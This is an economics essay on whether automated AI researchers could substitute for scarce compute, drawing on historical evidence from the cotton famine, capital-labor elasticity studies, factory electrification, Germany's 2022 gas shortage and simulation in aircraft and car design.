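Evidence from home appliances only partly supports the theory. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, a paper on oil prices and car technology, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) examined the air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogs between 1958 and 1993. They found "little evidence of significant inducement effects on overall technological change", although cooling responded more than heating. Manufacturers offered more of the efficient models when energy prices rose, but engineers already knew how to build them, so what looked like induced invention was partly a choice among known designs. This suggests that a laboratory can save compute quickly by adopting known methods, but that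 further savings may be limited once it has adopted them all.

Scarcity can attract inventors even when it doesn't show up in a price. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, measured how exposed each US crop was to damaging heat and found that new varieties and patents had shifted toward the more exposed crops since the mid-20th century. In their model, this shift can reduce or increase the damage from climate change, depending on whether the new technology substitutes for good weather or works best alongside it.

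### The cotton famine

The US Civil War gives the clearest evidence on timing. In 1860, Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports in 1861, British mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was hard to clean and prepare for spinning. The mills' output fell by as much as half. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used this sudden shortage to test whether a change in supplies redirects invention.

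Inventors responded quickly, with simple improvements in the first year of the war and more advanced machines later. Patents for gins, openers and carding machines, which dealt with the main bottlenecks in using Indian cotton, jumped compared with patents for other spinning machinery. Patenting peaked three years into the war and stayed high for a year or two after it ended. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer of textile machines, went through four gin designs in four years. In the 2014 draft of the paper, Hanlon calculates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

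Prices moved as the theory predicts. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, reaching its low in early 1862. It then recovered to at least its pre-war level and stayed there through 1874, even though Indian cotton had become far more plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices stayed low. Contemporaries considered both markets too small to justify much new machinery, so these two varieties serve as a rough control group.

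These inventors were making the abundant input more useful, which is not what a laboratory needs if compute and labor are complements. The two kinds of cotton were substitutes. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of σ = 1.96, and his own tentative estimates are above 5.5. Acemoglu's model predicts that invention goes to the abundant input when σ is above 1, so the episode fits the model, but it doesn't test the case of complements, where σ is below 1. The episode supports the claim that inventors can change direction within a year or two, but offers little support for the claim that they can save a scarce input that has no substitute.

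### When saving compute takes compute

A laboratory has some advantages over the mills. It invents for its own use, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside machine maker to notice a market. It can also see what it lacks from a long queue of experiments, whereas markets can be poor guides. Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, which no well-established study has shown to be effective.

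Research could still get stuck with the wrong methods. Methods that answer the same question are substitutes, even if compute and labor are complements. When δ is high, the method with a head start keeps attracting research. Acemoglu uses this argument to explain why markets left alone keep improving fossil fuel technology instead of renewables. If years of work have gone into methods built around large training runs, a new method that relies on many small ones may look worse for some time. A single laboratory can accept a temporary loss to switch methods, whereas an economy would need a subsidy or a tax.

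The more serious difference from the historical cases is that research on saving compute itself uses compute. Victorian engineers needed only Indian cotton to test a gin for Indian cotton, and they had plenty of it. Designing a more efficient engine takes little fuel compared with what the engine will save. In Acemoglu's model, inventors use either general output or scientists, so they never compete for the scarce input. But to find out whether an experiment that uses little compute gives the right answer, an AI laboratory has to compare it with one that uses a lot.

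Using compute in this way can soon raise output above its old level. Suppose a laboratory diverts 20% of its research compute to improving its methods and doubles the results per unit of compute every year. Its output of ordinary results drops to 80% of the old level at once, recovers after four months, and reaches 160% by the end of the year. If its methods improve by only 10% a year, output takes more than two years to recover.

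Automated researchers would speed up this work too, though not in proportion to their number. If the search for better methods has the same σ of 0.7 as other research, 900 times the labor makes it about 4.5 times as fast. A laboratory that used to halve the compute per result every two years would halve it about every five months, and its ceiling would rise faster than before despite the bottleneck. This assumes that methods research can itself use small experiments. If confirming each new method requires a tenth of the laboratory's annual compute, the laboratory can confirm at most ten a year, however many researchers it has and however good their ideas are.

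## How much do measured elasticities rise with time?

Theory does not settle how much easier substitution becomes with time, so economists have to measure the response to the same price change after one, five and ten years. They have done this well for international trade. The skeptics' elasticity of 0.7 is for capital and labor, where the evidence on timing is thinner and gives proponents of a fast takeoff only limited support.

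### Measuring a response that takes years

A common way to estimate σ between capital and labor is to compare firms that face different wages. Suppose wages are 10% higher in one city than in another, while machines cost the same in both. If σ = 0.4, firms in the higher-wage city use about 4% more capital per worker. But each worker costs 10% more, so these firms' spending on capital relative to labor is about 6% lower. A regression of relative spending on wages therefore has a slope of −0.6, and adding 1 gives σ.

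If wages rose only last year, most firms will not have replaced their equipment yet, so the same regression gives a lower σ. The estimate is even lower if firms expect the change to be temporary, because a company that expects wages to fall back next year has little reason to buy labor-saving machines that last 15 years.

Comparing prices and quantities ten years apart only partly solves this problem, because some of the price changes will have happened in year nine. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, show that if tariffs follow a random walk, such a comparison gives the average response over all horizons from zero to ten years. With their estimates, that average would be about 1.3, while the response after ten years is 2.1.

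They instead follow each tariff change separately. For each later year, they divide the change in trade by the part of the tariff change still in force. For example, if a tariff rises by 1%, three-quarters of the rise remains after ten years, and trade has fallen by 1.5%, the ten-year elasticity is 2. Three-quarters is roughly what remained in their data.

### Is 0.7 a short-run figure?

Epoch AI took the figure of 0.7 from a 2014 working paper by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), puts σ for US manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7. Oberfield and Raval used census records covering more than 180,000 plants and compared plants in high-wage areas with those in low-wage areas.

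These wage differences are very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between areas' wages in 1990 and 2000. A plant in a high-wage area has therefore usually faced high wages for years, and its owners could expect this when they chose its equipment. In putty-clay terms, the comparison includes firms' choices at the putty stage. It gives a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants, which Oberfield and Raval interpret as the long-run response to a permanent change in prices.

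For the whole sector, σ is higher. When wages rise everywhere, plants that use a lot of labor have to raise their prices most, and customers switch to goods from plants that use more machinery. The sector then uses more capital per worker even if no plant changes its methods. In simplified form,

σ(sector) = (1 − χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε

χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. It is 0 if they all use the same mix, and 1 if every plant uses only capital or only labor. ε measures how strongly a plant's size responds to its costs. In 1987, typical values were χ = 0.1, σ(plant) = 0.43 and ε = 2.9, which give 0.68 for an average industry. Shifts between industries raised the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72.

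So the 0.7 already allows firms years to adjust. Forethought's objection that most estimates measure how extra labor affects output the following year doesn't apply to it. The simplest form of the proponents' reply, that σ looks low because firms had no time to change their equipment, therefore fails for the number skeptics quote. By 2007, Oberfield and Raval's estimate had fallen to 0.54, which is even less favorable to proponents. In the CES formula with equal weights, that drop lowers the ceiling from five times today's pace to about 2.3 times.

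However, comparing areas misses most of the effect of invention. If high wages in Boston lead someone to invent a labor-saving machine, a plant in Alabama can buy it too, so comparing the two plants does not measure the machine's full effect. Oberfield and Raval write that if inventions spread nationwide, their estimate is a short-run figure with respect to new technology, and the long-run figure lies between it and 1. As a rough check, they tested whether plants respond to wages in nearby areas, and found no large response beyond the effect of local wages.

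Proponents can therefore still argue that automated researchers would invent new methods. But the gap between short-run and long-run estimates is evidence for this only if the long-run estimates include the effects of invention. In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, invention raises the elasticity only from 0.7 to 0.77.

About a third of the substitution in manufacturing comes from customers switching between plants. A laboratory could do something similar by moving effort from research that needs large training runs to research that mostly needs thought, such as better scaffolding. How much this helps depends on whether one kind of progress can replace the other, which we can't infer from the buying habits of factories' customers.

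### The same plants over time

Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants at five-year intervals, which is a more direct test of whether σ rises with time. They estimated a short-run σ of 0.21 (standard error 0.09) and a long-run σ of 0.34. The long-run value is about 60% higher, so the proponents are right about the direction, but still far below 1.

This method's long-run value is also below most estimates from comparing areas, perhaps partly because the method leaves out plants that open or close. When wages rise, labor-intensive plants are more likely to shut and new plants are more likely to use machinery. The comparison between areas includes these changes, and the figure for the whole sector also includes customers who switch between plants. The increase in σ from 0.21 to around 0.7 therefore comes only partly from the passage of time. The estimates also include more kinds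 of adjustment, which should raise σ according to the Le Chatelier principle.

Other long-run estimates are similar. Two studies of publicly traded firms, one American and one British, used lasting changes in the cost of capital instead of wages, and both found a σ of 0.4, according to Oberfield and Raval. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey, *σ: The Long and Short of It*, put the most likely range at 0.4 to 0.6. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for selective publication and for methods they considered unreliable.

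Those methods include comparisons between countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) used differences in the price of capital across countries to estimate a σ of 1.25, one of the best-known estimates above 1. Any argument for a fast takeoff that cites the literature's raw average relies partly on such studies.

### What stable income shares prove

Proponents can also point to the rough stability of labor's and capital's shares of income over the long run. Forethought cites the success of the Cobb-Douglas function as a model of long-run growth, and that success is due mainly to these stable shares. Wages have risen greatly relative to the price of machines, so if σ were well below 1, one might expect labor's share to have risen too.

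But technology can keep shares stable at any σ. Let w be the wage, r the price of capital, and B the productivity of a worker. With the productivity of capital held fixed, the CES function implies

labor's share / capital's share ∝ [(w/B)/r]^(1−σ)

If σ = 1, the exponent is zero and the shares never change. The shares also stay constant, whatever σ is, if w and B both grow by 2% a year while r stays the same. Each worker then costs more but does proportionally more work, so w/B doesn't change.

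Estimates from national data depend heavily on which of these explanations the economist assumes. In 1976, Ernst Berndt assumed that technology raised the productivity of both inputs equally and found a σ of 1. Later studies that let the two productivities grow at different rates found values between 0.5 and 0.9. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their marginal products over time cannot identify σ without an assumption of this kind.

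Shares have also been less stable recently. Labor's share of income fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011 in US manufacturing, and from 70% to 62% in the whole economy. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall in manufacturing to technological change and other shifts in demand that favored capital, which rising wages only partly offset. If invention tends to return shares to their old level, as in the models that give a long-run σ of 1, it did not do so within those four decades. Stable shares over a century fit a long-run σ of 1, but they would also fit a σ of 0.5, and they are no reason to expect quick adjustment.

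### Imports and missing parts

International trade provides the best evidence that substitution becomes much easier with time. Measuring this is difficult because governments often raise tariffs when imports surge, which makes tariffs look less effective than they are. Boehm and colleagues avoided this problem by using a World Trade Organization rule that a country must charge every member the same tariff, except those with which it has a special trade agreement. When a country raises a tariff because of a large supplier, small suppliers pay more too, although they didn't cause the increase. Boehm and colleagues compared imports from these small suppliers with imports from countries that had trade agreements, using data on 183 economies from 1995 to 2018.

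A 1% tariff increase reduced imports from the affected countries by 0.76% after one year, 1.24% after five and 2.12% after ten. The estimates changed little after year seven. In a simple trade model, these numbers are the σ between one country's version of a product and another's. They pass 1 in the third year, so goods that start as complements end up as substitutes. Proponents expect the same pattern in AI research. Boehm and colleagues infer from the slow adjustment that exporters' costs rise steeply when they try to change their sales quickly.

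The estimated rise depends heavily on which tariff changes are used. With all tariff changes, including those that imports may have caused, the elasticity rose only from 0.46 after one year to 0.62 after ten. Estimates also vary widely by product. They range from about 0.5 to 1.5 after one year, but in the long run they range from 0.75 for optical and precision instruments to about 5 for the most responsive goods, which include leather and textiles. We therefore can't infer a product's long-run elasticity from its short-run elasticity.

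It is also much easier to replace Polish shoes with Portuguese ones than to replace compute with thought, because the Portuguese shoes already exist and do the same job. A closer parallel in AI would be a laboratory switching from one company's chips to another's.

At the other extreme, the March 2011 earthquake in Japan's Tōhoku region cut off parts to factories that had almost no way to replace them. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019), Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar found that output at US subsidiaries of Japanese companies fell by about the same percentage as their imports. In a 2015 version of the paper, they estimated σ over the six months after the disaster. For these subsidiaries, it was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the combination of capital and labor. Other US firms that imported from Japan could substitute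 more easily between materials, with a σ of 0.4 to 0.6.

Japanese carmakers' North American production was almost 60% below trend in May 2011 but back to normal by September. A company that expects its usual parts to return within months has no reason to redesign a car around different ones. The near-zero estimates therefore describe a temporary shortage, and we can't infer from them what the same companies would have done if the parts had never come back.

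| Input pair | Horizon | σ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, and capital with labor | 6 months | 0.03 | Japanese-owned firms after the 2011 earthquake (Boehm and colleagues) |
| Japanese and other materials | 6 months | 0.2 | Same firms and method |
| Capital and labor, single plant | Short run, data every 5 years | 0.21 | Same plants over time (Oberfield and Raval) |
| Capital and labor, single plant | Long run | 0.34 | Same plants over time |
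| Capital and labor, single plant | Long run, existing technology | 0.3–0.5 | Lasting wage differences between areas |
| Capital and labor, all manufacturing | Long run, existing technology | 0.5–0.7 | Plant estimates plus shifts between plants |
| Imports from different countries | 1 year | 0.76 | Tariff changes affecting small suppliers (Boehm and colleagues) |
| Imports from different countries | 10 years | 2.12 | Same method |

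Only two of these studies measure the same response in both the short and the long run. In them, σ rises over time by a factor of 1.6 for capital and labor and 2.8 for imports. The energy estimates of Hassler and colleagues rise from almost zero to about 1, but their model largely assumes the long-run value. Substitution between compute and thought seems closer to substitution between capital and labor than to a choice between suppliers of the same product, so the factor of 1.6 is probably the better guide, at least until someone invents new research methods.

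### Ratios far outside the data

All of these estimates come from fairly small changes. If wages are twice as high in one area as in another and plants have a σ of 0.4, plants in the high-wage area use only 32% more capital per worker. At σ = 0.7, a laboratory would choose the 900-fold increase in labor from Forethought's simulations only if labor became about 17,000 times cheaper relative to compute, a far larger change than any factory in the census has faced.

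The ceiling of five times today's pace comes from putting Oberfield and Raval's figure for σ into a CES function, which holds σ constant. They do not claim that the figure applies so far from the data. They define σ for the sector as its response to a small change in prices at a given time, and explicitly avoid assuming any particular production function for manufacturing as a whole. In their model, σ also changes as the mix of plants changes.

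Suppose a laboratory's current method follows a CES function with σ = 0.7, and the laboratory also knows a method with σ = 1 that is half as productive at today's mix of inputs. Until labor has grown more than 20-fold, the laboratory does best using only the current method. Anyone who measured σ during that time would get 0.7 and infer a ceiling of five times today's research speed. But with 900 times the labor, the other method would make research 15 times as fast as today. Extrapolation can also mislead proponents, as in the earlier example of a laboratory whose σ looked like 1 until research hit a ceiling.

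Automated researchers may differ from today's in quality as well as number. Forethought points out that the economic estimates describe what happens when firms have more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. It cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is above the fivefold ceiling at σ = 0.7. If that guess is roughly right, better researchers must also get more out of each unit of compute, and counting them as extra workers would leave this out.

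## How long did past reorganizations take?

An elasticity measures how much firms respond to a price change. To learn what the firms did and why it took them so long, we need the histories of particular industries. In the best-known example, the electrification of American factories, about 40 years passed between the first motors and the large productivity gains of the 1920s. Economic historians still disagree about what caused the delay.

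### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system in detail. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, production stopped in the whole room.

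Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, at first only to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use cheap power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s, some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered a few related machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and could put machines for related tasks in the same room. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but this saved little money because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs.

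The final step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its machine's peak load. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, roofs could be lighter, and workers could see better. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

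In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from factories that had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and manufacturers with disappointing results may have been less eager to report them.

The next table combines Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors with the productivity data he cites, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

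| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of labor | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Manufacturing productivity changed little while factories converted the first half of their power to electricity, then rose quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity, measured as output relative to inputs of capital and labor, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

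Electrification was only one cause of the productivity growth in that decade, and estimates of its share range from a quarter to a half. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labor efficiently. Ford's assembly line methods were also spreading.

### Why did it take 40 years?

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared the electric motor with the computer. Both had spread for years without raising measured productivity much. In his view, the whole system of production had to change before either technology could deliver large gains. Several things delayed that change in factories.

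David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old plants that still worked. It was rarely profitable for an owner to scrap a sound steam engine and a building designed for shafts, much as in the putty-clay models. Many owners added motors to what they had. A shoe factory in Maine was still using electrically driven line shafts in 1962.

Data on individual factories support this explanation. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 almost all new mills started with it. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and three of those had moved into an existing factory.

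Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. The gain seems to have depended on switching entirely to electricity. Mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water power produced only 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This second comparison is between different mills, so better management may explain some of the gap.

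Damron concludes that reorganization produced much of the gain. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these explain little of the increase in output, and the mills did not run more night shifts or noticeably improve their products. Damron reaches this conclusion by elimination because the state reports do not record how the mills arranged their machines.

Factories also had to wait for cheap power, and no single factory could have sped this up much. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, utilities supplied 57%. In between, steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run, and utilities merged small local networks into regional ones. David and Wright add that utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments and attract investors. Real electricity prices fell substantially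 only after about 1914 to 1917.

The machines also needed redesigning, because toolmakers had built them for belts and pulleys. In 1904, the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools with motor operation alone in view." A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

Engineers worked out the main idea long before factories widely adopted it. In 1891, H. C. Spaulding argued that electricity was the best way to distribute power inside a factory, and by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large tools. Applying the idea was harder. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and design the installation for free, partly because installing a motor didn't guarantee higher output. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Forming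 the idea took about 20 years, and putting it into wide use took another 20.

### Was reorganization really the obstacle?

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue that economists have exaggerated the difficulty of reorganizing. They think the main obstacle was that most factories couldn't get cheap electricity.

The test uses the fact that early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances. It compares industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little, in urban counties with and without a hydroelectric plant within 70 km. If cheap electricity raised productivity, productivity in the power-intensive industries should have risen most, relative to the others, in the counties near hydropower.

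By 1900, output per worker near hydropower in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use had already gained 4% relative to one at the 25th percentile, compared with the same two industries elsewhere. The gain reached about 11% by 1920 and then stayed there. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries near hydropower also used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations, so they appear to have reorganized quickly.

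When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries across their whole sample, the gains did not appear until 1930. This may explain why earlier economists, who mostly used national data, found such long delays. A national average combines places that had cheap power early with places that got it decades later.

A mill in Columbia, South Carolina, shows how fast a factory could adapt in the right conditions. Its owners built it near a river in 1893 but found no practical way to carry power mechanically from the water wheels to the mill. General Electric proposed 17 motors to drive separate groups of machines, each far more powerful than any of that kind it had made before. The mill was running on them by 1894, about 30 years before the national surge in productivity. The mill was new and near a river, so the case fits both David's explanation and that of Fiszbein and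 colleagues.

The evidence for rapid gains relies on a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, so some counties counted as having hydropower in 1900 may not have had it yet. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only plants that existed in 1900, their results became much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. Even in the main results, nearly two-thirds of the eventual gain came after 1900. Electricity was still spreading during those years, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from waiting for power and how much from waiting for better factories.

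The two accounts also overlap. David and Wright had already given cheap electricity an important role, and Damron found that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. The new evidence mainly weakens the claim that firms need several decades to reorganize. Where power was available, 10 to 20 years seems more accurate, and a new factory could adopt the new organization at once.

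### Trial and error in French cotton mills

The mechanization of French cotton spinning shows the role of learning more clearly, because it involved less old plant. People had spun cotton at home, but the new machines required them to work together in a factory, and nobody in France had much experience designing such a building, dividing up the work or supervising the workers.

Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer studied this change in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, using surveys of individual plants from the start of the nineteenth century and from around 1840. In the early survey, productivity varied widely among mechanized mills, and many did very poorly despite using the same basic technology as the best. By the later survey, average productivity was much higher, mainly because the worst mills had disappeared. Metalworking and paper milling did not show the same pattern.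 They also adopted new technology, but their work already took place in plants that needed less reorganization.

Juhász and colleagues conclude that mill owners had to learn by trial and error how to organize a factory well. As this knowledge spread, newcomers copied the better methods. Much of the learning therefore happened as badly organized mills closed and better ones opened, which helps explain why it took decades. An owner could try only one or two designs in a lifetime, and might not know why a competitor's mill did better.

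This case is the strongest historical support for the view that reorganization itself is slow. It also weakens the idea that a laboratory could reorganize overnight because it has no old machinery to replace, since many of the French owners chose poor methods even with new machines and new buildings.

### German industry without Russian gas

German industry had to adjust much faster when it lost Russian gas in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans debated whether their economy could cope without that supply.

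In March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3% of GDP. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, thought the loss from a gas embargo could reach 12%, and some industry leaders feared an even larger one.

The forecasts differed so much partly because output is very sensitive to σ when σ is close to zero. Suppose gas accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 30%. Under the CES formula, output then falls by 2.3% if σ is 0.1, 11% if it is 0.05, and 30% if it is zero. Economists could hardly have used past data to tell which of these values was right, since German industry had never lost so much gas.

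Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Ruhnau et al.) estimated that gas use in the second half of the year was 23% below its normal level after allowing for the weather. Industry had begun to save gas in September 2021, when prices were already rising. Some companies switched their boilers to oil, and others imported products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by roughly a fifth during 2022, but industrial production as a whole fell far less.

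Economists still disagree about how well this went. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann argued in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) that the outcome confirmed the more optimistic forecasts, which Moll and Schularick had helped write. Krebs and Isabella Weber later countered that German output had fallen about 4% below its earlier trend, a loss comparable to those of other recent crises, and that government intervention had prevented a larger one. Russia also stopped the gas several months later than the forecasters had assumed, which gave Germany time to fill its storage and find other suppliers.

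Much of this dispute is about what would have happened without the gas crisis, because weak exports and rising interest rates also affected output. But both assessments imply some substitution, since losing 23% of the gas would have cut output by 23% if firms had been unable to substitute at all. For the same drop in gas, the same CES formula gives a loss of 4.6% if σ is 0.05 and 1% if it is 0.1.

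Scarce gas is a closer parallel to scarce compute than electrification is, but the German companies mostly used methods they already knew, and importing ammonia only moved the gas use to another country. The companies also had to adjust to a fairly small change, whereas a laboratory with 900 times as much cognitive labor and the same machines would have 99.9% less compute per researcher.

### Which delays came from what

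The table sorts the main delays by cause. The durations are rough, and the delays often overlapped.

| Cause | US electrification | French cotton spinning | German gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and learning | About 20 years before most engineers expected unit drive to win for large tools; toolmakers were still redesigning machines in the 1920s | Several decades of trial and error with factory organization | Weeks or months, because companies already knew most of the alternatives |
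| Replacing equipment | Decades in older factories; almost none in new ones | Minor, because most mills were new | Months for boilers and burners; much longer for new chemical plants |
| Coordination | About 20 years to build utilities that could supply most factories cheaply | Minor | About ten months for the first terminal to import liquefied gas |

The German import terminal shows how far urgency can shorten coordination delays. The government announced its plans in February 2022, parliament passed a law to speed up permits, and the terminal opened that December. American utilities had no comparable emergency and had to win customers and investors one region at a time.

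Delays also prolonged one another. Toolmakers had little reason to design lathes around electric motors while most of their customers still used belts, and factory owners had less reason to buy motors while few lathes were designed to use them. Solving only one of these problems in 1900 would have sped up electrification by less than the table suggests. This matters for AI laboratories because automated researchers would mainly shorten the delays from thinking and learning.

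A more basic limit of the electrification case is that factories reorganized to use a new input that became cheap and plentiful. In a laboratory with automated researchers, the plentiful input would be cognitive labor, while compute would be scarce. Electrification is therefore better evidence on how long a laboratory would take to find good uses for millions of researchers than on whether it could manage with less compute per researcher.

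Electrified factories did save on capital, which had not become plentiful. Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers raised their output per unit of capital by 52%, partly by fitting more work into the same buildings and keeping their machines busier. In the earlier example with a menu of research techniques, however, a laboratory needed 30 times as many results from each unit of compute to make full use of 900 times the labor. At the pace of those factories, a 30-fold gain would take about 80 years.

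## How far has simulation replaced physical experiments?

A laboratory short of compute has to learn more from each compute-intensive experiment. Engineers in several fields have dealt with a similar problem for decades by calculating the results of physical tests instead of running them. Boeing used this approach to cut the number of wings it tested for a new airliner to about a seventh, but developers of fighter aircraft did not reduce their testing.

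### Airliner wings

Engineers traditionally tested a wing by putting a scale model in a wind tunnel and measuring the forces on it. In computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a program instead divides the space around a virtual aircraft into millions of cells and calculates how air flows between them.

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 in 1980 but 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, the company's director of airplane performance told a US Senate subcommittee (Garrett 2006, *Testimony of Michael Garrett*). The 11 wings also took fewer people and less time to design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gives 50 to 60 wings for the 767, which would make the reduction about fivefold.

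Testing fell by less than the number of wings. Tinoco's *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (2009), which gives the same counts of wings, puts the reduction in wind-tunnel testing for shaping Boeing's aircraft at 50%. CFD runs rose 60-fold as the number of wings fell, according to a chart from Boeing (2008), and the company's computing capacity rose almost 90-fold between 1996 and 2005, according to Garrett's figures.

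Boeing also changed how it designed wings. Engineers used to draw a wing, test it and modify it. In the 1980s, this method stopped meeting their targets for drag (air resistance), so they began to choose the air pressure they wanted at each point on the wing and calculate a shape that would produce it. When that method also fell short in the 1990s, they had software search for the shape with the least drag. Tinoco, who worked at Boeing, attributes these changes to "desperation".

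A sevenfold reduction over 25 years is about 7.5% a year. At that pace, the 30-fold gain in results per unit of compute from the earlier menu of research techniques would take 44 years. An AI laboratory could probably go faster than Boeing, which developed a new airliner only about once a decade and so had few chances to try a new process from start to finish.

### Where airflow calculations fail

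CFD works best when air follows the wing's surface smoothly, as it does in normal cruising flight. When a plane flies slowly with its nose high, or turns hard, the air can break away from the wing and form turbulent eddies. Standard programs calculate the average flow and estimate the effect of the eddies with simplified formulas, called turbulence models, instead of calculating each eddy.

These formulas are unreliable once the air separates from the wing. *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design* (Raj, 2024) gives the example of a small tailless drone. When its nose pointed more than 15 degrees above the oncoming air, different turbulence models in the same program predicted different amounts of lift, and none matched the wind-tunnel data. *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014), a report for NASA, concluded that this weakness had confined reliable CFD to a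 "small but important region" of the conditions designers care about.

Fighter aircraft spend much more time outside that region than airliners do. Raj reports that the F-22's developers used more than 40,000 hours of wind-tunnel testing. The later F-35's developers used more than 48,000 hours, although they had much better computers.

Newer programs calculate the largest eddies directly, which takes much more computing. NASA wants them to predict an airliner's maximum lift to within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a May 2025 workshop that assessed this effort. Participants agreed that progress had been significant. But nobody had yet shown that the main new method could predict the lift of a realistic aircraft shape that researchers had not already used to check their programs. At low angles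 of attack, away from maximum lift, it often did worse than the standard method, which needs less computing.

Regulators still require flight tests for many conditions. Juan Alonso, a researcher on the 2014 study, told Aerospace America that predictions for many of these conditions are not accurate enough to replace a flight, and that nobody knows their margin of error.

### Car crashes

A crash simulation divides a car into small elements and calculates how each one bends. Stefan Thomke's *Enlightened Experimentation* (2001) describes how BMW used such simulations to make a car safer in side impacts. In earlier crashes, the pillar behind the front door had folded near the bottom. Engineers assumed they should reinforce it there, but one wanted to check. The simulation showed that a stronger base made the car less safe, because the pillar then folded higher up, nearer the passenger's chest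 and head. The team weakened the base instead.

After 91 simulated crashes, the design protected passengers about 30% better. Two physical crashes confirmed the result and cost more than all the simulations together. Cheap simulations also improved the design, because with only physical prototypes the team would probably not have tested an assumption that seemed obvious.

BMW has since expanded its use of simulation, running about 90,000 crash simulations for the latest 7 Series, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). German authorities now accept simulations in place of some of the physical crash tests a new car must pass before it can go on sale. The company had checked its simulations against physical crashes for about 20 years, and independent inspectors audited the method before the authorities approved it. BMW does not say how many physical tests it has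 replaced.

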